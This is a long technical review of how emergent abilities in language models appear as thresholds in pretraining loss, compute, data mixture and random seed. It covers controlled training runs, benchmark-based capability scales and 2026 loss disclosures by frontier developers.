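Most released model families have only a few sizes, so researchers would like to plot many families together. This helps to locate a threshold only if models at the same position on the horizontal axis have about the same ability, even if their developers trained them differently. Parameter count meets this condition poorly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text. LLaMA also used less compute, so compute fails in the same comparison. Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed pretraining loss as the axis and trained their own models to test it.

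### A shared threshold in pretraining loss

Of the three main models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens (2,000 per parameter), the one with 6 billion on 3 trillion (500 per parameter), and the one with 32 billion on 2.5 trillion (78 per parameter). All three used the same tokeniser, architecture and data, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The team saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens during training. They scored the checkpoints on 12 datasets, half in English and half in Chinese, covering factual recall, common sense, pronouns, reading comprehension, exams and mathematical word problems.

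The three models' scores fell on a single curve for each dataset when the team plotted them against loss, but on separate curves for most datasets when the team used compute instead. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

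Du and colleagues suspect that performance improves late on four of the datasets because they are harder. The format alone doesn't explain the delay, because RACE, one of the eight datasets on which performance improves smoothly, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt. However, each RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer.

Checkpoints are an imperfect substitute for finished models, because developers lower the learning rate during a run and a model performs best once that schedule is complete. The team therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete schedule, using 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with similar loss again had similar final scores, but none scored clearly above chance on the four hard datasets. The same relationship between loss and score held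 on easier tasks for two outside families, LLaMA and Pythia. Neither family can be used to test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model is at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not publish the necessary curves. The evidence for a shared threshold on the four hard datasets therefore comes mainly from three training runs.

The researchers also checked whether right-or-wrong marking had created the threshold, as the mirage argument would suggest. On MMLU and C-Eval, they tracked the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, here the squared errors summed over all four options. The probability rose above chance at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but that improvement could have come entirely from the models losing a preference for one letter. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores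 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. The models scored below 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold. An overconfident model that knew a little could also score above 0.75, but this is unlikely here because accuracy was at chance over the same stretch.

Xia and colleagues found that the probability of the correct option improved smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that the wrong options also become more probable, so this measure can improve well before a model gets better at choosing an answer. They did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems, where only an exact final answer counts, so the scoring rule may have contributed to those two thresholds.

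Du and colleagues went on to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. They write performance above chance as

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. In their plots performance climbs gradually from zero below η, so the curve has a kink and no jump. This is how a second-order transition would look, but a crossover with a slow start would be hard to tell apart from it.

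### How one loss value becomes a boundary line

If loss alone determines whether a model can do a task, the phase boundary is a contour line of the loss law. Setting the Chinchilla formula equal to the threshold gives

L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b = η,

which is a curve in the plane of parameters and tokens. Models on one side of it can do the task and models on the other side can't.

Suppose η is 0.5 above the irreducible loss L₀, both exponents are 1/3, and the limited size and limited data of a model on the boundary each add 0.25 to its loss. A model with half as many parameters has a size term of 0.315, so its data term has to shrink to 0.185. That takes about 2.5 times as many tokens and 23% more compute. A model with an eighth of the parameters has a size term of 0.5, so no finite amount of data would bring its loss down to η. The boundary is a curve that approaches a vertical line at a minimum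 model size and a horizontal line at a minimum amount of data.

With the number of tokens held fixed, Du and colleagues derive the threshold in parameters as

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α),

where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. This is how a threshold in loss produces the thresholds in model size that Wei and colleagues observed in 2022.

A shared loss axis would make a capability map much easier to draw, because the loss law would supply the contours and each task would need only one more number, its own η. The idea is also testable. Contour lines never cross, so two tasks' boundaries should never cross either, and any model that can do the harder task should be able to do the easier one. In some pretraining experiments, larger models did better on rare tasks than smaller models with the same overall loss, which would break this pattern.

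### When losses cannot be compared

Du's models lined up on the loss axis because they shared their data and tokeniser. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text a token holds. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a document, but one tokeniser packs four bytes of text into each token and the other five. If the first model has a loss of 2.2, the second has a loss of 2.75, although they predict the document equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and converting to bits gives 0.79 bits per byte for both models.

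The choice of text is harder to correct for. Source code is more predictable than conversation, so a loss of 2.2 on Du's mixture of English and Chinese can't be converted to an equivalent loss on code. Using the same test text for every model helps, but a model that trained on more code will still have a lower loss on code without knowing any more history. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who changed the training corpus and found that models with lower loss were not always better at learning from examples in the prompt. They also cite Tay and colleagues, who found that models with different architectures could have the same pretraining loss but perform differently after fine-tuning.

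### Measuring scale with benchmark scores

Another way to place model families on a common axis is to infer each model's position from its test results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. This method finds the few weighted averages of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming.

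Their model has two steps. Within a family, each component S grows linearly with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ · log C + ν,

where θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. The error E on some more complex task then depends only on the components, in the same way for every family:

E ≈ h · σ(w·S + c).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, w and c are constants fitted for the task, and h is a scale factor between 0.8 and 1.

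The first step fits well for the first component, with an R² above 0.9 in every family shown, but the families differ greatly in efficiency. By the published fits, reaching a score of −0.1 on the first component takes about 9.5 × 10²¹ operations in the Qwen1.5 family and 1.5 × 10²³ in the BLOOM family, roughly 16 times as many. An ability that appeared at this score would seem to have very different compute thresholds in the two families. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert each model's score into the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it, and use that as the horizontal axis. This also works for models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4, because it requires only their scores.

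With this many models on one axis, the researchers found that several abilities described as emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. This result is strong for forecasting but weaker as evidence that no boundary exists. The fitted curve is a logistic function, which is smooth by construction, so only a poor fit could have revealed a jump. The axis is also built from benchmark scores, including MMLU and GSM8K. Benchmarks that rise above chance at the same loss, as four of Du's did, each show a threshold when plotted against loss but rise together smoothly when plotted against one another.

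Benchmarks also wear out as models improve, which makes it hard to compare models several years apart. Ho and colleagues addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method as item response theory, a technique from educational testing that puts test-takers and tests on one scale. In its usual form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

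σ(k_b · (c_m − d_b)),

where c_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and k_b sets how steeply scores rise. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each. On this scale a benchmark's threshold is its difficulty d_b, and the width of the rise is proportional to 1/k_b. As in Ruan's method, the curve is smooth by assumption.

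Forecasters sometimes use release date as the axis. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates to predict models' Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used the ratings to predict agent benchmark scores. This method needs no information about training, but it relies on developers continuing to improve their models at the same pace.

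### What parameters and tokens leave out

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much training choices other than parameter and token counts matter. They recorded details of the architecture and data make-up of 92 open pretrained models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained one predictor that used only the parameter and token counts and another that could use any of the recorded features, then tested both on held-out models. The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

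The table gives the average error in percentage points on four of the benchmarks. The first column of errors is for a predictor that gives every model the median score.

| Benchmark | Median score | Parameters and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval: writing short programs | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada: predicting the last word of a passage | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

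Parameter and token counts alone remove about two thirds of the prediction error on MMLU but less than a third on HumanEval. A map with only those two axes would therefore be fairly accurate for exam questions but quite imprecise for programming.

The share of code in the training data was one of the most important extra features. Models with more code did better on HumanEval, but above roughly 20–25% they did worse on language tasks. Liu and colleagues put the best compromise at 15–25%. They tested this by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed, though about 8% code worked best when only language tasks counted. The models were small and the runs short, and the researchers compared losses because differences in accuracy might not have been significant at that size. The results still suggest that the boundary for a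 programming task moves with the mixing ratio, so a parameter threshold means little unless the share of code is also given.

### Loss and capability in frontier models

In late 2026, two leading developers published loss figures they had previously kept private. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out part of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 showed major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve important open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

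This is the closest thing to a published list of loss thresholds for frontier models, but it is much less precise than Du's. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing what each model could do. Each figure is the loss of a model that had the ability, so the threshold could lie anywhere between that model's loss and the previous model's. The models also differed in their data and post-training.

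Post-training is the largest problem for the loss axis because it can greatly improve a model without changing the pretrained model's loss. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's loss curve and a comparison of loss with capability, as scored by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

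| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3, so ranking models by loss can give the wrong order of capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a smaller effect, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. A loss threshold can therefore describe what pretraining makes possible, but a phase diagram of finished models needs at least one more axis for post-training.

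The two measures also sped up at different times. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it did before. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then began to fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out the company's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

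The horizontal axis is the date, so the acceleration doesn't by itself show a change in how loss depends on model size and data. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the break reflects one company's schedule, but it would still cause errors in any forecast that used release date to measure scale.

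Losses are harder to compare across developers because their test text and tokenisers differ. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that the Anthropic and OpenAI curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company uses its own data and units. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing one of its base models on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokeniser, and measured a loss of 0.819. OpenAI's own series may also be inconsistent, since the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and, according to thezvi, may not have corrected for the change.

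The gain in ability from a given fall in loss is also hard to judge. OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss of its test set, and expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20% of the avoidable loss if the irreducible loss were 0.6, but only 8% if it were 0.3.

### Why a boundary in parameters or operations dates

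Developers keep getting more from the same compute, and Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, and IT之家 reports that many took far fewer.

At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁴ operations one year will need about 1.7 × 10²³ the next and 2.8 × 10²² the year after. A boundary stated as a number of operations is therefore correct only for training recipes of about the same date. The sixfold reduction is also an average. The compute needed could fall much faster for an ability that depends on a particular kind of data, once developers start to include that data, and might hardly change for another ability.

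Parameter thresholds become outdated for the same reason. LLaMA, for example, outperformed GPT-3 with fewer parameters. Loss thresholds should last longer. A better optimiser reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, so it lowers the compute threshold without changing the loss threshold. Changes to the data or post-training can still move both.

### What released models cannot show

Comparing models can reveal an axis that predicts capability well, but it can't show which training choice caused a threshold. Newer models tend to have more training tokens, different data, better architectures and more reinforcement learning than older ones. Because these changes nearly always happen together, a statistical model can't reliably separate their effects. Liu and colleagues call their results observational for this reason, and say their sample has few models above 50 billion parameters.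 The sample also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Even Du's controlled runs used a lower learning rate and larger batches for the larger models, as is normal practice.

Many of the relevant settings are secret. Few developers release their training data, so Liu's team estimated its make-up by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorting them into categories. Where they could check, the estimated share of web text correlated well with the true share (r = 0.92), but estimates of finer details of style were less reliable. A similar method could not recover a learning rate or the frequency of one rare task.

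A released model usually comes from a single training run. If two neighbouring sizes in a family fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the cause could be their size or their random seeds.

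## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

Most published scaling curves also rely on a single training run at each size, usually because of cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses single runs for its main results because its experiments at 3 billion parameters alone took about 1.07 trillion tokens. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) used the same seed, 42, for 30 architectures and attributed the differences between them purely to depth and width. But a shared seed doesn't remove the effect of chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the starting weights one seed produces in networks of different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

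For a smooth quantity such as loss, one run per size can be a good use of compute. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models. They found that loss can vary by up to about 4% between initialisations. They still recommend training more sizes rather than repeating seeds, because a curve fitted through many sizes averages out the noise. This advice assumes that runs at one size scatter around a single value. If they fall into two groups, the fitted curve passes between the groups and may not match any actual model.

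Benchmark averages often vary little between seeds. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. On MMLU they averaged 25.9%, close to guessing. When the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same data mixture, its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens, measured by either accuracy or a continuous score. The ten smaller models had probably stopped well short of that threshold, so their close agreement on MMLU is weak evidence of how much seeds matter near it. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained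 on 100 billion tokens, even with the order of the data held fixed.

### Two groups of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues measured the full spread of outcomes by training small transformers hundreds of times at each size on two tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the digits of the sum in reverse order, with markers showing which digits line up. The networks trained on sequences up to length 30 for counting and 35 for addition, and were tested at lengths 60 and 40, respectively. They trained until they had mastered the shorter sequences, so the test measured whether they had learned a procedure that works at any length.

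The researchers trained each model size with 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They varied width (the number of attention heads in each layer) and depth separately. For addition, they tried 1 to 12 heads with six layers, and 1 to 12 layers with eight heads.

At many sizes, the exact-match scores formed two clusters, one of poor runs and one of good runs, with few in between. Scaling curves could look very different when the team followed a single seed number across sizes. On counting, seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line. The team chose these seeds, the most extreme of 250, to show the range.

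Training only one model per size can easily make a steady rise in success probability look like a sudden switch or an erratic curve. Suppose that the success probability at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a developer trains one model at each size. The chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success is 57%, and the switch could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

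If a share q of runs succeed, with an average score of A₁, and the failed runs average A₀, then the mean score is

mean = q·A₁ + (1 − q)·A₀.

For addition, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if the model got more than 20% of the long sums right. Over most of the range, q, A₁ and the mean all rose gradually with size, but the most common score stayed in the low cluster until the high cluster became the taller of the two, and then it jumped. A developer who trains one model per size will tend to get the most common score at each size, and so see a jump.

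The rise was gradual except at its very beginning. No addition runs were highly successful with only one attention head or with fewer than three layers. Highly successful runs appeared at two heads or three layers, where the distribution immediately split into separate clusters rather than gradually stretching into two. A majority of runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which successes first appear as the minimum capacity the task requires. The counting results support this interpretation, because one-layer networks of every width were nearly perfect at length 30 and all failed at length 60.

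The evidence for a sharp minimum has limits. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success probability could still be as high as about 1.5%. The steps between small network sizes are also coarse. Depth changes by whole layers, and going from one head to two doubles the width, which roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer. A smooth but fairly quick rise in success probability across either step could therefore look like a sharp minimum.

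When the team widened four-layer networks on the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose. The average score among successful runs (those with at least 50% accuracy) kept improving with width, so the dip came entirely from a lower probability of success. Wu and Lo traced similar U-shaped curves to a mixture of easy and hard questions with opposite trends, but here the questions were all of one kind and the curve came from averaging over successful and failed seeds. A phase diagram could therefore have a region where success is less likely between two regions of reliable success.

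Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) proposed in an early version of the work, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, that depth raises the chance of success and width improves the runs that succeed. In the 2026 results for addition, the success probability and the quality of successful runs both improved with width and with depth, so any difference between the roles of width and depth is one of degree.

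### Two groups under a continuous score

Exact-match scoring alone could have created the two clusters, much as it creates jumps across sizes according to the mirage argument. Suppose that the error rate per token varies between seeds and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 up to 1, with no clusters. If an answer has 40 tokens and errors are independent, about 31% of runs will score below 10% on exact match and about 36% will score above 90%. The remaining third will score in between, so the histogram will have two peaks.

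Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with a continuous metric. For each test sequence they took the loss on every token, given the correct tokens before it, and kept the largest:

error = average over sequences of maxᵢ (loss on token i).

Like exact match, this score depends on the weakest token in the answer, but it varies continuously instead of marking the answer right or wrong. The more common average over tokens would dilute rare mistakes. In a 40-token answer, one token with a loss of 8 adds only 0.2 to the average, while the maximum is 8.

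Taking a maximum can't turn a small difference between two runs into a large one. If the largest losses of two runs on a sequence differ by 4, their losses on some token differ by at least 4. So a gap between two clusters under this score must come from a gap at least as large in the token losses. In the example of evenly spread error rates, the losses would form a single peak near zero with a thinning tail.

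On addition, the runs still formed two clusters when measured by highest loss, and also when measured by the lowest probability given to any token. Thresholded scoring alone therefore cannot explain the split. The result for counting is weaker. Its failed runs had a wide range of losses, and only about a quarter of runs failed even with two layers, the setting with the clearest division.

### Language models with a reset top layer

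Pretraining hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated fresh runs with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the model with 0.5 billion parameters. The control parameter was the MMLU share of the mixture.

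When 5% of the data were MMLU questions, most of the 80 runs scored near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because these models did not produce valid answer letters. When the share was 10%, some runs scored near 0% and the others scored 25% or more. When it was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level. The threshold therefore mainly reflects when models learn the answer format, although models that scored above 25% had also recovered some of their knowledge.

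The split at 10% also appeared in the log-likelihood. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. In the runs with 5% MMLU, the loss formed clusters even though nearly all the models had zero accuracy. Ordinary training loss, averaged over all text, barely varied across the same number of seeds and formed one smooth peak.

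At a 10% share, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached or passed the guessing level in every run. Its outcomes split only at lower shares, where the team trained 20 resets per mixture. This suggests that a larger model needs a smaller share of task data, which is consistent with a tilted phase boundary. However, the larger model made five passes through the data and the smaller one made two, so they differed in more than size.

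The main limitation is that only the upper part of each network started afresh. Every run began with the same lower layers from Qwen2.5's original pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that models can relearn a lost ability in an all-or-nothing way, but not how often complete pretraining runs would have acquired it. The true spread between complete runs could be larger or smaller.

A third experiment did train models from scratch, but on artificial English. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one that moves the main verb's auxiliary and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They were then tested on new sentences for which the rules give different questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?".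 With 80 seeds and a data mixture that favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy. Six-layer networks applied one rule more consistently, so most scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

### When abilities appear in fifty Pythia runs

The best evidence from ordinary pretraining comes from the Pythia family. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added enough runs to give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens, and the seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the batches.

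Van der Wal and colleagues emphasise that the runs are similar. At each size, benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in training loss. Individual answers agreed much less. At the end of training, agreement between two runs of the same size was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each question has four options that models choose equally often, two runs with this score would give the same answer on about 63% of questions. Runs with almost the same average accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in which questions they get right.

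*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, follows single abilities through the same fifty runs. Each test is one prompt with one correct next token, and a model has the ability if it ranks that token first at the end of training. The researchers then searched the saved checkpoints for the one where this first happened. They used four tests:

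- copying the last item of a sequence that the prompt has already shown once;
- completing a word, such as "attention", that appeared earlier in the text;
- continuing a numbered list;
- naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people.

On the copying test, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Successful seeds of the same size learned to copy at widely different points in training, and larger models learned earlier on average. Even small models learned the easier task of word completion early, but most seeds of around 124 million parameters often failed at the harder task of identifying the recipient.

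Within a run, the correct token's probability rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the rise happened within roughly 0.7% of the run. Averaging over many questions would smooth out such changes, which could explain the consistent curves that van der Wal and colleagues found.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without an ability with the first one that had it. An attention head computes a pattern S, which sets how much each position draws on every other, and applies it to the information V stored at those positions to produce its output, SV. The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, copied one head's pattern S′, and inserted it into the earlier checkpoint to give S′V, without changing any weights. They tested the heads one at a time, then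 inserted together the 16 patterns that had most raised the correct token's probability.

This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier model already had most of the other machinery it needed, but its heads did not yet attend to the right tokens. No single head was enough. Copying, for example, needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the item to copy. Because the test is causal, it is stronger evidence than observing that attention and ability changed together. But the team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt it used to demonstrate the result. In the 410-million-parameter models, different copying prompts shared about 23% of their important heads on average, compared with 5% expected by chance, so the mechanism is partly common to the task and partly specific to the prompt. All four abilities are elementary, and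 every model in the experiment had fewer than 500 million parameters.

### Why some attention patterns take so long to learn

Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that each have a single correct attention pattern, which natural text lacks. In one, the network reads a row of S random bits and must produce a new row, where each bit indicates whether s particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. With S = 8, the networks learned the task for every value of s. With S = 16, they struggled when s was near 8. With S = 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless s was 1 or 32.

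The other task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. This pattern is equally simple at any row length, but the network took longer to start improving on longer rows, and at 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, improvement began after about 100 steps at every length. Finding the pattern was therefore harder for the network than learning the rest of the computation.

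Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why context length has this effect. Suppose that only one of T tokens matters, and that each token is a list of d numbers. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token receives a weight of just 1/T and the network gets little signal about what to do with it. As it slowly learns to use that token, attending to it becomes more worthwhile, and more attention in turn strengthens the signal. This feedback ends the plateau abruptly. In their simplified model, the time needed to bring the loss down to a fraction 1 − ε of its starting value is

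t = (T√d / 2) · ln(εT√d).

Doubling the context length T therefore slightly more than doubles the wait. Repeating the relevant token B times in the context has about the same effect as dividing T by B. In ordinary two-layer transformers, the wait grew more slowly, roughly as T^0.8.

Because of these delays, the probability that a run succeeds depends on how long it trains. A run counts as a failure if its plateau outlasts the training budget, even if it would have succeeded a little later. Suppose a run has the same chance of finding the pattern in every billion tokens, and half of all seeds find it within 100 billion. Then 75% will have found it by 200 billion tokens and 94% by 400 billion. Larger models may succeed more often because they have more heads. In both artificial tasks, adding heads lowered the final loss, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern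 independently. If each head had a 5% chance of finding it, the success probability would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. This probability would rise smoothly with the number of heads, even though each run either finds the pattern or doesn't.

Longer training helps only some stuck runs, and the seed alone does not determine which. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) trained three seeds at each of several widths. At width 192, one run was stuck after 40,000 steps, but a separate 200,000-step run with the same seed did better. At width 256, two of the longer runs stayed stuck, including one whose seed had escaped in the shorter run.

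### Success probability and its two boundaries

Rounding errors can change the outcome of a training run even when the seed is fixed. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, where it may show grokking, a long-delayed jump from memorising examples to solving new ones. Changing the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 pairs of runs with identical seeds. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed it in 19 of 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall share of successful runs. That share is the better order parameter for a phase diagram because it is a reproducible property of the training settings, while the result of one run near a threshold may not be.

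Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, plots this quantity directly. The task is to read a string of bits and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A run succeeds if it gets at least 80% of unseen strings entirely right at some point in 120 passes through its data. Ma fitted the success probability with

P(N) = 1 / (1 + (N_c/N)^(1/w)),

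where N is the number of training strings, N_c the number at which half the runs succeed, and w the width of the rise. For transformers on strings of 12 positions, N_c was about 1,100 and w about 0.26, so P climbs from 10% to 90% as the data grow threefold. Individual runs could still learn abruptly. At 20 positions the rise was broader, with w at 0.57. A true phase transition should sharpen as the system grows, so these results give no sign of one, although three string lengths are too few to settle the matter. Some runs also lost the ability later and then regained it, so a map should state whether it counts runs that ever succeed or only those that succeed at the end.

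Three of these experiments show the passage from failure to success along an axis of data.

| Experiment | Setting varied | Most runs fail | Runs split | Nearly all runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters: MMLU answer format | MMLU share of training data | 5% | 10% | above 20% |
| Ootani: last digit of a·b + c·d | Share of all possible inputs used in training | 10% (0 of 5 runs) | 20% (4 of 10) | 30% (10 of 10) |
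| Ma: parity, 12 positions, fitted curve | Number of training strings | 630 (10% succeed) | 1,100 (50%) | 2,000 (90%) |

A single line on a map can't represent such a band. One useful boundary is the minimum size that can learn the task, where the success probability first rises above zero. Another is the size at which most runs learn it, where the probability passes one half. These two sizes were far apart in the addition experiment. Both also depend on the other settings. None of Ootani's ten runs learned the task in the table at about 8% coverage of the possible inputs, which made the network look too small, but the same network learned it almost perfectly at 40%.

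The boundary that matters depends on the decision. A developer planning a product wants the model size at which success is likely, while someone worried about a dangerous ability needs the smallest size at which it is possible. If 10% of training runs at some size produce the ability, there is a 90% chance that a single test model won't have it. But if ten developers each train one model of that size, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the models will.

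## Pretraining experiments that vary model size and data together

To draw a boundary in two dimensions, researchers have to train a separate model at each combination of settings, for example every model size with every task frequency. Two groups have done this with language models trained mainly on real text. Both added artificial material because nobody can reliably count how often a natural task occurs in a large corpus, where it may be worded in many ways. The researchers knew how often the artificial material occurred and could be confident that the answers did not appear elsewhere in the training data.

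### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how models memorise facts. They invented people and gave each one a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer. They then mixed short biographies of these people into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their two control parameters were model size and the mixing ratio r, here the share of the training data from the biographies. To score a model, they gave it the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the sentence with the right fact.

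The main sweep covered models of the Pythia design with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens, at ratios from 0.1 upwards. At a fixed ratio, models below a certain size memorised very few of the biographies, and models above it memorised most of them. At a fixed size, there was also a threshold in the ratio. The 410-million-parameter models, which had 1.28 million people to memorise, scored near zero at ratios up to 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4. The 70-million-parameter models, trained with three seeds, had 320,000 people to memorise.

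| Mixing ratio | Facts memorised by the 70-million-parameter models |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
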